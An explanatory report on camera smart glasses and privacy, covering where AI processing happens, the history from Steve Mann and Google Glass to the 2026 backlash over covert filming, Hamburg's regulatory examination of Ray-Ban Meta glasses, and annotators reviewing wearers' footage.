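# Camera Wearables and Privacy: Processing on the Device, Processing in the Cloud, and the People Who Are Filmed

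## Camera wearables and where their data can be processed

A camera wearable is a device with a camera, worn on the body, usually as glasses and sometimes as a pin or pendant. Google Glass, a head-worn computer with a small display, reached its first users in 2013. AI assistants are a newer addition. They take in pictures and speech and answer in ordinary language, so wearers can ask about whatever is in front of them. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 research papers, defines smart glasses by five traits: a frame that resembles ordinary glasses, sensors in the frame, some computing power or a connection to it, a design suited to public use, and an unblocked view of the surroundings.

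The wearer is the person wearing the device. A bystander is anyone else within range of its camera or microphones. A provider is a company that makes the device or runs its assistant, and one pair of glasses can have several.

*From Seeing to Acting* (Zhang, Chen and Liu, 2026) sorts the smart glasses of 2025 and 2026 into four groups: models with a camera and speakers, such as Ray-Ban Meta Gen 2 and Rokid AI Glasses Style; models that add a display, such as RayNeo X3 Pro; models with a display and no camera, such as Halliday G2; and platforms for developers and researchers. Most wearers hear answers rather than read them, because glasses without a display made up 96% of AI glasses shipments in the first half of 2026, according to a Counterpoint Research count reported in *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year* (Horne, 2026).

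### From the lens to the spoken answer

Suppose a person wearing camera glasses looks at a sign abroad, says the wake word (the phrase that activates the assistant) and asks, "What does this sign say?" The microphones in the frame are already running, and a small processor next to them compares the last moments of sound with the wake word and overwrites whatever doesn't match. When it finds a match, the device records the question and the camera takes a picture. The glasses send both over a short-range radio link to the wearer's phone, where the provider's app forwards them over the internet to the provider's servers. There a multimodal model, which handles images and sound as well as text, performs inference, which means running a trained model on new input to get an answer. The phone relays the reply to the glasses, which play it through speakers near the wearer's ears.

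*VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that connected Ray-Ban Meta glasses, through a custom phone app, to Gemini Live, Google's service for spoken conversation with a model. The camera sent 24 frames a second to the phone, and the app kept about one of them. It compressed that frame to a JPEG file at 50% quality and sent it with 100-millisecond pieces of sound over a connection that stayed open for the whole session. The model processed the sound directly instead of a transcript, which cut the delay and preserved the speaker's tone. It also means that the server receives the voice of anyone else the microphones pick up. If the wearer wanted something done, such as putting a product in an Amazon basket, the model passed the task to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (a program that carries out tasks in several steps) on a Mac or a virtual private server.

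Meta's own assistant may select and compress images differently, but VisionClaw shows how many parties one request can involve. Meta made the glasses, Google ran the model, and the agent worked on a third machine. The wearer wanted only a few words from a notice, but the frame may also include people walking past, a number plate and the screen of somebody's phone.

### Four places where inference can happen

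Nothing in the request itself fixes where the model has to run. Gao and colleagues allow for computing in the frame, on a phone or PC, and on remote servers. For privacy it matters a good deal what kind of remote server it is, which makes four places in all:

- The glasses: a chip in the frame runs the model, and the picture never has to leave the device. Battery and heat restrict this to small models.
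- The phone: the picture crosses the radio link, and the phone's larger processor runs the model. The term on-device processing covers both the glasses and the phone, since in either case raw images need not leave the wearer's hardware.
- The ordinary cloud: the provider's servers run the model. Encryption can protect the picture from eavesdroppers on the way, but the servers have to decrypt it to use it, so the provider is technically able to read it, copy it or keep it.
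- The confidential cloud: servers run the model inside a hardware-protected area whose contents their operator is not supposed to be able to read. Engineers call this confidential computing. Before sending anything, the user's device can check a signed proof of which software the server is running, a step known as remote attestation.

When a model runs on the phone, the app need not upload the picture for processing. Local inference does not by itself prevent the app from uploading a copy, however, because the app normally comes from the provider and has an internet connection.

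A single request can also use several of these places. In VisionClaw, the phone discarded roughly 23 of every 24 video frames before Google's servers interpreted the rest. Ordinary smart glasses detect the wake word on the glasses themselves, even if everything afterwards happens in the cloud. An advertisement for "on-device AI" may therefore refer to only one step, and a buyer would have to ask which one and what leaves the device after it.

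### Three meanings of "always-on"

Manufacturers, journalists and researchers use "always-on" to describe devices that behave very differently. The table separates three levels by what the sensors do and who starts them.

| Level | Microphones | Camera | Who starts it | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listening for a wake word | Run continuously, for detection on the device | Off until a request | The wearer, for each request | The usual mode of Ray-Ban Meta and similar glasses |
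| Live session | Stream to the assistant | Streams images to the assistant | The wearer, once per session | Meta's Live AI; VisionClaw |
| Continuous sensing | Run without a command | Runs without a command | Nobody, once the wearer has switched it on | Reported tests at Meta |

VisionClaw belongs in the middle row, although its subtitle describes "always-on" agents, because four of its developers who used it in daily life logged 25.8 hours over 55 active days, or about 28 minutes per active day. The levels still differ greatly in how many pictures they involve. The question about the sign takes one picture, a half-hour session at VisionClaw's rate sends about 1,800, and a device that kept up that rate for twelve hours would produce more than 43,000.

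None of Meta's current glasses work at that last level, but the company appears to be preparing for it. In July 2026, *Meta could be working on always-seeing, always-hearing smart glasses* (Sarwar, 2026) reported tests of a "super sensing" mode that would gather information about the wearer's life and feed it to an AI agent. Two days later, *Now Meta wants its glasses camera to be "always-on"* (O'Boyle, 2026) described the same plan. Meta may still change or drop it.

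Meta's announcements since then have been more about its AI agent, Muse, than about the camera. Meta demonstrated Muse, which can book reservations and order groceries, at its Connect conference in September. *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg called it the "centerpiece" of Meta's outlook for AI. *Meta's Muse AI agent is coming to its AI glasses* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the glasses will also get Muse. On the day of the keynote, Siddiqui (2026), in *Meta is working on making Muse its smart glasses assistant*, described a leak in which Muse was the default assistant and Live AI was one of its possible features. A continuous view of the wearer's day is more useful for an agent that runs errands than for an assistant that reads signs, so Meta has a reason to encourage longer sessions.

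### Capturing, processing and storing

A device captures light or sound when its sensor turns it into data, processes the data when software operates on it, and stores the data when it keeps a copy. Each step can happen without the next. An ordinary photograph saved in the glasses' memory is captured and stored without any AI model. A wake-word detector captures and processes sound all day but need not keep any of it.

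Bitkom's *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses*, a guide that the German digital industry association issued in November 2026, makes the distinction between processing camera images and recording them central to its treatment of privacy. One of its headings states that a camera is not the same as a recording. Bitkom represents the industry and has an interest in this distinction, because a camera that only processes images sounds less intrusive than one that records. The distinction is still technically correct.

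Zhang and colleagues offer a formula that helps to locate the difference. They describe a pair of smart glasses as a function:

(y, s′, α) = F(o, s, q; B)

Here o is the recent stream of images, sound and other signals from the wearer's position, s is what the system already holds in memory, q is what the wearer wants, and B is the budget of weight, power, heat and network access. The outputs are the feedback y, the updated memory s′ and an optional action α. When the wearer asks about the sign, o contains the photograph, q contains the request, y is the spoken translation, and there is no action. If the system keeps nothing from the exchange, s′ equals s, and the system has processed the data without storing it. If it adds the sign to a diary of the wearer's day, s′ includes that new entry.

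The formula has no separate term for copies that the provider keeps for its own purposes, such as server logs. These copies can count only as part of a general "privacy risk", which a designer has to keep below a limit, along with delay, energy use, heat and social disruption. A system can also delete every image and still keep the information it extracted from them. VisionClaw's app accumulated a transcript during each session, and 16% of its developers' interactions were to save something, such as notes from a paper document.

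In cloud processing, a server must hold the picture in its working memory while the model runs. The provider's software and rules determine whether a copy is kept afterwards. A bystander who notices the glasses cannot tell by looking whether they are capturing images, where the processing happens or what is kept.

### How many people wear them

Shipments are the best available guide to the number of devices in use, though the firms that count them disagree. Omdia's *Global AI glasses shipments reach 8.7 million units* (2026) reports that shipments rose 322% in 2025 to 8.7 million units, of which Meta shipped 7.4 million. Omdia's *Global AI Glasses Shipments More Than Doubled in 1H26* (2026) reports a record 4.2 million for the first half of 2026, up 127%. Telecompaper's *Over 4 mln AI glasses ship in H1, Meta takes 80% of market* gives the same total for that half. The two Omdia figures add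 up to 12.9 million pairs in eighteen months.

These figures do not fit together well. Growth of 127% to 4.2 million implies about 1.85 million units in the first half of 2025, which leaves nearly 6.9 million for the second half. Shipments in the "record" first half of 2026 would then have fallen by more than a third from the previous half. Counterpoint Research's *Global Smart Glasses Ecosystem & Market Trends H1 2026 Update* (2026) instead reports 22% growth between those two halves. Applying that rate to Omdia's 4.2 million would put 2025 at only about 5.3 million, and the eighteen months at 9.5 million. A fair estimate is that 9 to 13 million pairs were shipped between January 2025 and June 2026. Fewer are in use, because some are still in shops or have been put away by their owners.

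The estimates differ partly because they use different definitions. Counterpoint's broad category of smart glasses grew by 212% year on year in the first half of 2026, and the narrower category of AI glasses that Horne reported grew by 263%. TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026), which relays figures from the research firm IDC, reports 2.494 million "audio and camera glasses" for the second quarter alone, a label that may include models without a camera. Omdia and Counterpoint agree that Meta makes more than four in five pairs, so its choices largely determine where the images from these devices go.

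Sales growth for the Ray-Ban Meta glasses has slowed from earlier in the year, according to KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, a Reuters story from October. EssilorLuxottica, the Franco-Italian company that makes the glasses with Meta, increased its wearables revenue, which includes hearing glasses, by 20% at constant exchange rates in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026). Revenue for the whole group grew by 7.2%, according to EssilorLuxottica's *Chiffre d'affaires T3* (2026).

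In the spring, Omdia forecast more than 15 million units for 2026 (Cyprus Mail, *Global AI glasses shipments surge in 2025 as Meta dominates market*, 2026). Reaching that would take over 10.8 million in the second half, more than two and a half times the first-half total, which looks unlikely. Meta launched a cheaper line of its own design in June (Eadicicco, *Meta is now designing its own, cheaper AI smart glasses*, 2026), which could help. Google planned to release glasses with its Gemini assistant by the end of the year, but they would come too late to add much to the 2026 total.

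### The provider and the bystander

The request about the sign raises the questions of what the provider learns and what happens to the bystander who was walking past, which people often conflate in public debate. Where the data is processed largely determines whether the provider receives the picture, the wearer's voice, a few words of text, or nothing. It often has very little effect on what happens to the bystander. If the glasses do all the processing, the provider may receive nothing, but the wearer can still save the photograph of the bystander, post it, or run software on the phone that matches the face to a name.

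## The public debate since the first head-worn cameras

### Steve Mann and recording from below

Steve Mann, an engineer at the University of Toronto, wore cameras on his head for decades before any large company sold a head-worn one. In *Sousveillance*, a personal account, he traces the work to a childhood hobby. The encyclopedia article *Steve Mann (inventor)* dates his continuous online broadcasts of daily life to 1994–96.

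In *Sousveillance* (2003), Mann, Nolan and Wellman built the term from the French words for "below" and "to watch". They use "surveillance" for an organisation observing people and "sousveillance" for people recording the organisation, as when a Los Angeles resident filmed police officers beating Rodney King. They call it "coveillance" when one citizen watches another.

In 2001 Mann and his students tried out the idea in the streets, shops and malls of a large Canadian city. In one performance the wearer walked through evening crowds with a projector that threw live video of passers-by onto the pavement. Few people objected, and some asked what the wearer was selling. Shop staff were less friendly, and the strongest objections came from places with many surveillance cameras, such as casinos and jewellers. Staff often relented if the wearer claimed to have no control over the camera, or complained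 loudly into a headset to a "boss". These were staged events without a control group, and the team mostly described reactions rather than counting them.

University of Toronto's *Mann argues for right to sousveillance in MIT Technology Review editorial* reports that, by Mann's account, three McDonald's employees assaulted him on 1 July 2012 because of his eyewear. Mann coined "McVeillance" for businesses that film their customers but forbid customers to film back. He then backed a proposal in the New York State Assembly to give recording by individuals the same legal standing as surveillance.

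Lifelogging cameras were meant to help people remember. Microsoft researchers built the SenseCam, which hung from the neck and took pictures automatically. A Swedish company sold the Narrative Clip, which took a photograph every 30 seconds. Neither reached a mass market, but both took pictures without the wearer deciding to take each one or making a gesture that a bystander could notice.

### Google Glass, 2012 to 2015

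Google announced Glass in April 2012 and sold early units for $1,500 to testers it called Explorers. On 16 May 2013, eight members of a bipartisan privacy caucus in the US Congress sent the company eight questions, which are reproduced in *Google Glass and Privacy* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group. The members first noted that Google had collected data from unencrypted wireless networks and had recently agreed to pay $7 million to settle with 38 states. They asked how it would keep Glass from collecting data about non-users without consent. They also asked whether a wearer could use face recognition to identify someone, and whether that person could opt out.

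By early June Google had announced that it would not approve any face recognition apps for Glass until privacy protections existed. This did not satisfy Joe Barton, the caucus's co-chair. Stern (2013), in *Google Glass Explainer Too Little for Privacy-Sensitive Congressman*, reported that Barton was most unhappy with Google's answers about people who did not use the device.

On 18 June 2013, Canada's privacy commissioner and 36 other data protection authorities also sent Google eight questions (Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2013). They asked what information Google collected through Glass, what it shared with app developers and how it meant to use the data. They also asked to see any privacy risk assessment and to test the device themselves.

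Google (2013) replied nine days later that a wearer had to speak a command or press a button to take a picture, and that the screen, which other people could see, had to stay lit throughout a video. It repeated that it would approve no face recognition apps "at this time". In the letter, Google addressed what wearers might do but did not explain what it would do with the recordings or respond to the request to test the device. Canada's commissioner planned to raise the remaining concerns in person, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Stoddart to meet Google officials about concerns with Glass product*.

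The safeguards were also easier to defeat than the letter implied. EPIC noted that one developer had already written an app that took a picture when the wearer winked. *Smart glasses and data protection* (2019), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes how hackers in 2013 and 2014 replaced the operating system on Glass and switched off the signals meant for people nearby.

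Google predicted in its letter that some places would make their own rules, as they had for phones and cameras. Several had already done so. Forbes reported the first bans in March 2013, before Google had sold Glass to the public, and in June the NBA asked the basketball player Victor Oladipo to take his off at the league's draft, for reasons that remained unclear. In 2014 the trade body for British cinemas advised its members to keep wearable cameras out of auditoriums even when no film was playing. Its chief executive, Phil Clapp, said staff would find it hard to tell when one was recording.

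Google opened sales of Glass to the general public in spring 2014 and stopped making it for consumers in January 2015. There is only thin evidence that privacy objections were the cause. Glass was expensive and looked odd, and the EDPS cites a survey in which privacy fears did little to change people's intention to adopt smart glasses. But the survey doesn't rule out privacy objections, because buyers with no privacy worries of their own may still avoid a product that makes other people hostile.

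### Cameras that look like ordinary glasses

In 2016 Snap, the company behind Snapchat, introduced Spectacles, sunglasses with a camera but no display that cost less than €200. The wearer pressed a button to record ten seconds of video and could extend a clip to thirty. *Analyzing the Use of Camera Glasses in the Wild* (2019) found that participants used them mostly when they were with other people or doing something active. In a YouGov survey that the EDPS reproduces, between 31% and 55% of respondents expected to feel uncomfortable near someone wearing Spectacles, depending on the respondent's sex and on whether the wearer was a friend or a stranger.

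Facebook, soon to be renamed Meta, launched Ray-Ban Stories with EssilorLuxottica in 2021, and European regulators promptly questioned whether people would notice the small recording light. The Ray-Ban Meta glasses followed in 2023. Bystanders could recognise Glass from across a room, whereas manufacturers now aim for devices indistinguishable from ordinary eyewear, according to CNIL's *Smart glasses* (2026), a compendium that the French regulator coordinated for the G7 privacy authorities. The ordinary look spares wearers embarrassment, but it also deprives bystanders of the best warning they had.

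### The backlash of 2026

Much of the anger in 2026 was about videos posted by men who call themselves pick-up artists and film themselves approaching women. *Researchers Show How Meta's 'Pervert Glasses' Are Used to Harass Women* (Cole, 2026) describes the usual script, in which a man walks up to a woman in a shop, outside a café or on her way home from a bar, delivers a line, and carries on after she has laughed nervously or told him to leave.

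The figures that journalists quote most come from four researchers who analysed 350 public Instagram videos from 2023 to 2026. University of Sydney's *Smart glasses pose new harassment risks, new research suggests* (2026) reports that they classified about 60% of the interactions in a subset of covert videos as potential harassment. In about 43% of the videos, the women also faced abusive comments online, some of which revealed personal details. Hong (2026), in *People are going to extreme lengths to stop themselves from being filmed*, wrongly applies the 60% to the whole collection. The team chose videos linked to pick-up communities, so the percentages describe that genre and don't show how many wearers film in this way.

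For women who are filmed, the posting can be worse than the encounter. Techwalla's *Smart Glasses Privacy Concerns* describes a BBC report about "Alice", who learned from a friend that a stranger had filmed her. The video already had more than 40,000 views, and the man who posted it offered to remove it for a fee. CBS News' *Woman covertly filmed by Meta AI smart glasses* (2026) quotes another woman as saying "I had no say".

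Police and prosecutors have opened cases in several countries, all of them built on accusations that courts have yet to test:

- In France, Paris prosecutors are investigating complaints that men secretly filmed women in public and made money from the footage, according to Tech Times UK's *'Like He Had Betrayed My Confidence'* (2026).
- In Milton, Georgia, police allege that a man used camera glasses to record a 13-year-old girl's bedroom window. They say that a dog in the recording matched one in the suspect's home, as WSB-TV's *Smart glasses used to spy into teen girl’s bedroom, police say* (2026) reported.
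- YAC News' *Meta glasses used to film women and girls without consent* (2026), from a little-known outlet, adds cases in Spain, South Korea and Japan.

Institutions acted against the glasses before the courts could try anyone over their use. Courts in England and Wales banned them in August 2026 (Bonk, *England and Wales ban Meta Glasses from courtrooms*, 2026), after New York's courts had done the same (MediaPost, *Meta Smart Glasses Banned In England, Wales Courtrooms*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *Meta smart glasses*, lists American school districts, the immigration agency ICE, NBA arenas, a hacker conference and a British pub chain among those that acted within about two weeks. They did not coordinate and had different reasons, but none could tell whether someone wearing the glasses was recording. The list had grown by November, according to Parvez (2026), in *Some places have already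 banned AI glasses*.

British cinemas returned to the subject on 20 August, citing film piracy and customers' privacy. Their trade body, still led by Clapp, reported that many operators now restrict camera glasses, though it knew of no outright bans. Its advice on Google Glass was still on its website. It also acknowledged a drawback of bans that had mattered less in 2014. Smart glasses can show subtitles to people with hearing loss and help people with poor sight, so a ban also excludes some of the people who need them most.

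Campaigners want more than rules for individual venues. TechRadar's *Forget Wetherspoons* describes activists hacking billboards in London and calls for a complete ban on sales in the UK. In October BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, wrote to two EU commissioners and the chair of the European Data Protection Board. Its letter, *Covert surveillance through “smart” glasses must not become the norm in Europe*, asks them to assess the risks and strengthen safeguards.

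Meta says in its defence that wearers cannot switch off the recording light and that the camera stops working if someone covers the light. Hong reports that Instagram, which Meta owns, has disabled several accounts that had gathered millions of followers with footage from the glasses. Both measures target the conduct of individual wearers, as most of Google's measures did in 2013.

### Individuals, companies and the state

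Critics of camera glasses fear three different watchers, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

Most of the 2026 cases stem from fear of other individuals. EPIC described this fear in detail in the days of Glass, giving examples such as covert pictures of women's bodies and an abuser who finds a former partner through a photograph tagged with its location. Mann and colleagues call this kind of watching between individuals coveillance. Their defence of sousveillance applies to recording people in power, as when a customer films a shop's security guard, so it doesn't cover a man who films a stranger at the gym.

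Critics of the companies fear that the provider accumulates pictures of people who never agreed to its terms. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) warned in 2013 that Google would hold everything Glass recorded and could use it to build profiles of passers-by. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, now tells prospective buyers that they are probably not the only ones who can see their footage. Meta faces a lawsuit over reports that its subcontractors viewed intimate recordings, and reports of a feature called NameTag have revived the question about face recognition that members of Congress put to Google.

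Police may demand recordings that a wearer or a company holds, and EPIC wanted them to need a warrant each time. Officers can also wear the glasses themselves. New York's police tested Glass in 2014, and reports in early 2018 described Chinese officers using smart glasses to compare faces in a crowd with a database of suspects. The EDPS argued that parliaments, rather than police forces, should decide on such uses.

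When a citizen films the police to hold them to account and the footage is stored on a company's server, the police can request it as evidence. Processing the footage on the glasses or phone would leave the company with less to hand over, but officers could still seek the recording from its owner.

### The chilling effect

Some critics argue that camera glasses do harm even when they record nothing. The argument goes back to the Panopticon, a prison the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed so that inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching and would have to behave as if one always was. JURIST's *Invisible Panopticon* (2026) applies the idea to AI glasses but notes that scholars disagree about the theory.

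EPIC described a person in a bar who sees someone wearing Glass and cannot tell whether it is on. To be safe, the person assumes it is and is more careful about what they say. If enough people do this, they lose the chance to be candid or anonymous in public. EPIC suggested that some women and girls might avoid buying birth control or visiting a clinic for fear of being filmed.

The first step is plausible. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that the subtle gestures and voice commands that operate camera glasses lead bystanders to assume continuous recording, although the usual products take pictures only on request. The later steps are less certain, because EPIC offers reasoning and examples but no measurements of what people do differently. The comparison with a prison is also loose, since a guard can punish an inmate and most wearers have no authority over anyone. Wearers do have an audience,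 though, and what happened to "Alice" suggests that this can be enough to make people careful. If the effect is real, on-device processing would do little to reduce it, since the person in the bar would notice no difference.

### The "tech panic" reply

Defenders of the glasses answer that earlier cameras met similar objections. Alex Ambrose works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that generally opposes rules aimed at a single technology. *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses* (Ambrose, 2026) treats the British bans, a German criminal complaint and a petition to end UK sales as stages of a predictable "tech panic cycle". Critics attacked the first cameras and then camera phones in much the same terms. Police body cameras met resistance in the 2010s, and opinion later shifted largely in their favour.

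Defenders of camera glasses have several good arguments. Almost everyone already carries a phone that can stream video all day without any warning light. People can also do serious damage with ordinary pictures. *TikTok, Do Your Thing* (2025) documents users who find a stranger's name and account from an image alone, often without the stranger knowing. Much of the conduct that alarms critics may already be illegal, since every US state has laws on recording conversations. The New York courts that ban smart glasses also ban filming with phones, so they are applying an old rule to a new device. A blanket ban would also take the glasses away from blind people who rely on them to identify objects and avoid hazards.

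The historical comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because people also changed the law while they were getting used to cameras. In 1890 the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, alarmed by instantaneous photography and the popular press, argued for a legal right to privacy. In 1903 New York made it unlawful to use a person's picture in advertising without written consent.

Phones differ from glasses mainly in how easily the person being filmed can notice the camera. Gene Kang, a lawyer quoted by Hong, points out that people know when a phone is in their face, and that someone who knows and does not object may have given implied consent. Consent is much harder to infer with glasses. A raised phone already warns people that they may be filmed, so its lack of a warning light, which Ambrose counts against it, matters less than it seems.

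People can hide phones too, and EPIC mentioned web forums for covert phone pictures in the Glass era, but hiding a phone takes effort and usually gives the camera a poor view. Glasses can film from eye level through a whole conversation while leaving both hands free, and they are just as inconspicuous when the wearer means no harm. Hong reports that the Sydney researchers found more severe harassment with more covert-looking devices. This is consistent with the critics' case but doesn't prove it, because men who intend to harass women may prefer a hidden camera.

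Norms can adapt only if people know when to apply them. A cinema usher can see a phone and ask the customer to put it away, but would have to inspect every pair of glasses in the audience to find those with cameras. Ambrose proposes outlawing accessories that block the recording light, just as many states prohibit covers that hide a licence plate from toll cameras. That would be a sensible law, but it would help bystanders only if they notice the light.

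## What today's smart glasses send to the company and what happens to it

Ray-Ban Meta glasses are the best-documented case. A regulator has taken a pair apart, and journalists have interviewed people who say they reviewed footage from the glasses. How much Meta receives depends mainly on whether the wearer uses the glasses as a camera or as an assistant.

### A photo, a video and a question

A wearer can take a photo by pressing a button on the frame. The first-generation glasses save it to their 32 gigabytes of memory, and Ray-Ban's return instructions imply that it stays there until the wearer imports it to a phone using Meta's companion app, which is called Meta AI, like the assistant. The photo is then an ordinary file on the phone. If the phone backs up its pictures automatically, a copy may go to Apple or Google, regardless of what Meta does.

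A wearer can take a photo with Meta's glasses without the company receiving it. Meta receives a copy if the wearer posts the photo on Instagram or Facebook, asks the glasses' assistant about it, or has turned on "cloud media", an optional setting that lets Meta's servers process and temporarily store what the glasses capture.

Meta still receives some data about a wearer who does none of this. PPC Land (2026), a news site about digital marketing, reports that the app sent Meta diagnostic data every time it synced. The data included the device model, the operating system version and a persistent identifier that would let Meta recognise the same device across syncs.

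A video follows the same route, but it contains more about other people because the glasses record sound through five microphones. A wearer who films a friend in a café also records the conversation at the next table. Wearers can also livestream to Meta's social media platforms, as Carleton University notes. Meta then receives the video as it is filmed, before the wearer can review it.

A question to the assistant, which begins with "Hey Meta, look and…", sends the most, because both the picture and the wearer's voice leave the phone. @Scale's *Advancing AI Wearables* (2025), Meta's account of building the system, describes the aim as an assistant that senses what its users sense. Meta's servers interpret the request. *Meta Ray-Bans*, from the German technology news site heise online, explains that video goes to those servers as soon as Meta AI is involved. Swedish reporters who tested this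 in early 2026 found that the AI functions needed an internet connection and that the paired phone contacted servers in Sweden and Denmark, according to the news aggregator Particle's *Meta’s Ray‑Ban AI Glasses Under EU Scrutiny After Reports of Human Review*.

Accidental recordings seem to add little to what the glasses send to the company. In tests by the Hamburg data protection authority, the wake phrase worked almost only for the wearer, which the investigators attributed to the placement of the microphones. Similar-sounding words such as "metamorphosis" occasionally triggered the system, but it generally detected the mistake and stopped.

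### How Hamburg's regulator examined the glasses

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (HmbBfDI) is the German regional regulator responsible for Meta's services. It began examining the glasses in summer 2025, prompted by press coverage and by information from the Irish regulator, which leads the supervision of Meta in the EU. According to HmbBfDI's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, staff started by buying two pairs and trying them in the authority's IT laboratory and in everyday situations. Forensic specialists also opened one pair to study its parts.

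The authority published its 53-page final report on 10 September 2026. The investigators examined in detail the first-generation Ray-Ban Meta Wayfarer, which Meta released in 2023, and compared its recording light with that of the second generation. They studied the data in three ways.

The specialists dismantled the frame and found a Qualcomm processor and a memory chip from the Chinese manufacturer BIWIN. They wanted to read the memory chip directly so they could see what the glasses store without having to rely on Meta's software. They could not, because the chip had no accessible contact points and did not work with standard adapters.

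The investigators installed the companion app on a Google Pixel 7 phone running Android 13, unpacked its code and monitored its connections to Meta. Encryption hid the contents of most connections, and the investigators could decrypt the traffic to only one destination, which received the diagnostic data described above. They also examined the app's files on the phone and found a database named StellaDatabase. Some of its tables had names that suggested face recognition, but those tables were empty.

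EU law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The investigators filed one access request through Meta's account settings on 24 March 2026 and another in April. The second produced an export that included device and data logs.

### What the investigators could not see

Each of these methods has limits. The investigators could not read the chip, so they could not independently confirm what remains on the glasses after an import or a deletion. Encrypted traffic shows when a phone contacts a server and roughly how much it sends, but not which pictures or words it sends. HmbBfDI nevertheless wrote in its annual report that it had learned useful things about the type and extent of the transfers. An access request shows what Meta reports about an account, but an outsider cannot tell whether the list is complete.

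The encryption that keeps eavesdroppers out also stops a regulator from checking the provider's description of its service. Finding out what happens on Meta's servers requires asking Meta or inspecting the servers, which the Irish regulator is in a better position to do than HmbBfDI. HmbBfDI had already given the Irish regulator a long list of questions and planned to send it the final report, after which the Irish regulator could recommend changes or take measures.

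The investigation therefore provides strong evidence about the app and the frame but much weaker evidence about the servers. The investigators tested the app on one Android phone, and Meta changed the app during the testing. Nicolaus (2026) points out in *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen* that the authority also left some of its methods unclear, such as the distances and angles from which it judged the recording light.

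### Several records of one question

The investigators found that an exchange such as asking the assistant about a sign left traces in several places, though the wearer probably thinks of it as one event.

The app keeps a log on the phone. For every voice command, it records the time, the stages of the request from listening through processing to inactive, and the text of the answer the assistant read aloud. Someone with access to the phone's storage, such as a forensic examiner, could use this log to reconstruct part of what the wearer asked about, even without the pictures.

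The exchange also appears in the wearer's chat history with Meta AI. When the investigators tested the app in autumn 2025, they could not delete these chats in bulk. Meta added a "Delete All Chats" function in spring 2026. But the same requests are also stored in a "Voice Activity Log" in a different menu, which deleting the chats does not clear, so wearers who want to erase their history have to clear both.

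The app has a section called "Data & Privacy", where wearers would expect to find such controls, but the investigators found only a way to export data there. The setting for withdrawing consent to the storage of voice recordings was several menus deep, under the device settings. Most of the choices that a wearer can make also have narrower effects than their names suggest:

| What the wearer does | What it changes | What remains |
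|---|---|---|
| Deletes the chat history | The chats disappear from the app | The same requests in the Voice Activity Log |
| Withdraws consent to voice storage | Meta saves no new recordings | Recordings that Meta saved earlier |
| Objects to AI training | Meta may not use the interactions for training | Cloud processing of every new request, and whatever a model has already learned |

Personal data is hardest to deal with once a model has learned from it. HmbBfDI's investigators cited a 2024 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, where the EU's regulators coordinate, on how personal data can become embedded in a model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training). Deleting the original recording does not change those parameters, and in some circumstances people can extract the data through later conversations with the model.

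### How defaults decide what Meta gets

Few people change default settings, so Meta's defaults affect what it collects more than the options in its menus do. In April 2025, Meta emailed owners of the glasses about two changes, as nextpit reported in *Are Your Ray-Ban Smart Glasses Spying on You?* AI features that use the camera would stay on unless the wearer switched off "Hey Meta", and wearers could no longer stop Meta from storing their voice recordings, only delete them afterwards. Meta's voice privacy notice at the time allowed it to keep recordings and transcripts for up to a year to improve its products.

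Before this change, a wearer had to refuse voice storage only once, but afterward they had to keep returning to the app to delete new recordings. The rule evidently wasn't the same everywhere, because Hamburg's investigators found a setting for withdrawing consent to voice storage in the version they examined.

In April 2025, Meta announced that it would train its AI models on European adults' public posts and their interactions with Meta AI, including questions that wearers ask through the glasses. It began on 27 May, and it uses these questions unless the wearer objects. Meta internally calls the material "Flywheel data". The name fits the business logic, since people's use of the assistant improves the model, and a better model attracts more use.

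Not opting out is poor evidence that a user agrees. PPC Land cites a 2025 survey in which only 7% of German users of Meta's services wanted the company to train AI on their data. A wearer among the other 93% may still contribute data because they missed the announcement or never found the opt-out form.

Bystanders have even less control. According to Hamburg's investigators, Meta lets people who appear in someone else's interactions object, but the process is much more cumbersome than the wearer's, and an objection does not apply to earlier data. A bystander would also have to know that a particular stranger had asked Meta AI about a scene they were in. Reuter (2026) reports in *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken* that the authority concluded Meta regularly lacks a legal basis for this training.

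Meta confirmed in October 2025 that from December it would also use people's interactions with its assistant to personalise advertising, although it initially exempted users in the EU, Britain and South Korea. A question about a pair of shoes in a shop window is commercially useful even if Meta discards the picture immediately, because the words alone show what the wearer wants.

### The annotators in Nairobi

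In late February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that data annotators in Kenya were looking at footage from Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. The annotators worked in Nairobi for Sama, a Meta subcontractor. Annotators prepare examples for training AI by, among other things, drawing boxes around objects in pictures and labelling video and speech, according to Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users’ intimate moments*. For example, a model learns to recognise a kettle from many pictures in which somebody has marked the kettle. Pictures from real wearers are especially useful because they are as badly framed and cluttered as the ones the assistant will have to interpret later.

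The footage is also much more private than pictures people choose to publish. Workers told the newspapers that they had seen nudity, sexual activity and credit card details, according to PetaPixel's *Disturbing Report Says Workers are Watching Private Footage* (2026). One worker described people using the toilet or undressing and thought they could not have known that the camera was on. Another said, "We see everything – from living rooms to naked bodies" (Business Standard, 2026). To prevent leaks, Sama banned workers' personal devices from the office.

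The reporters interviewed about 30 annotators, so the accounts are hard to dismiss as one person's grievance. The interviews don't show how often intimate clips turn up or exactly how each clip reached the annotators, and workers probably remember intimate clips better than thousands of dull ones. One worker's explanation was that people can record themselves without realising it. This is plausible because the camera points wherever the wearer's head does, especially if the wearer forgets that a live session is running.

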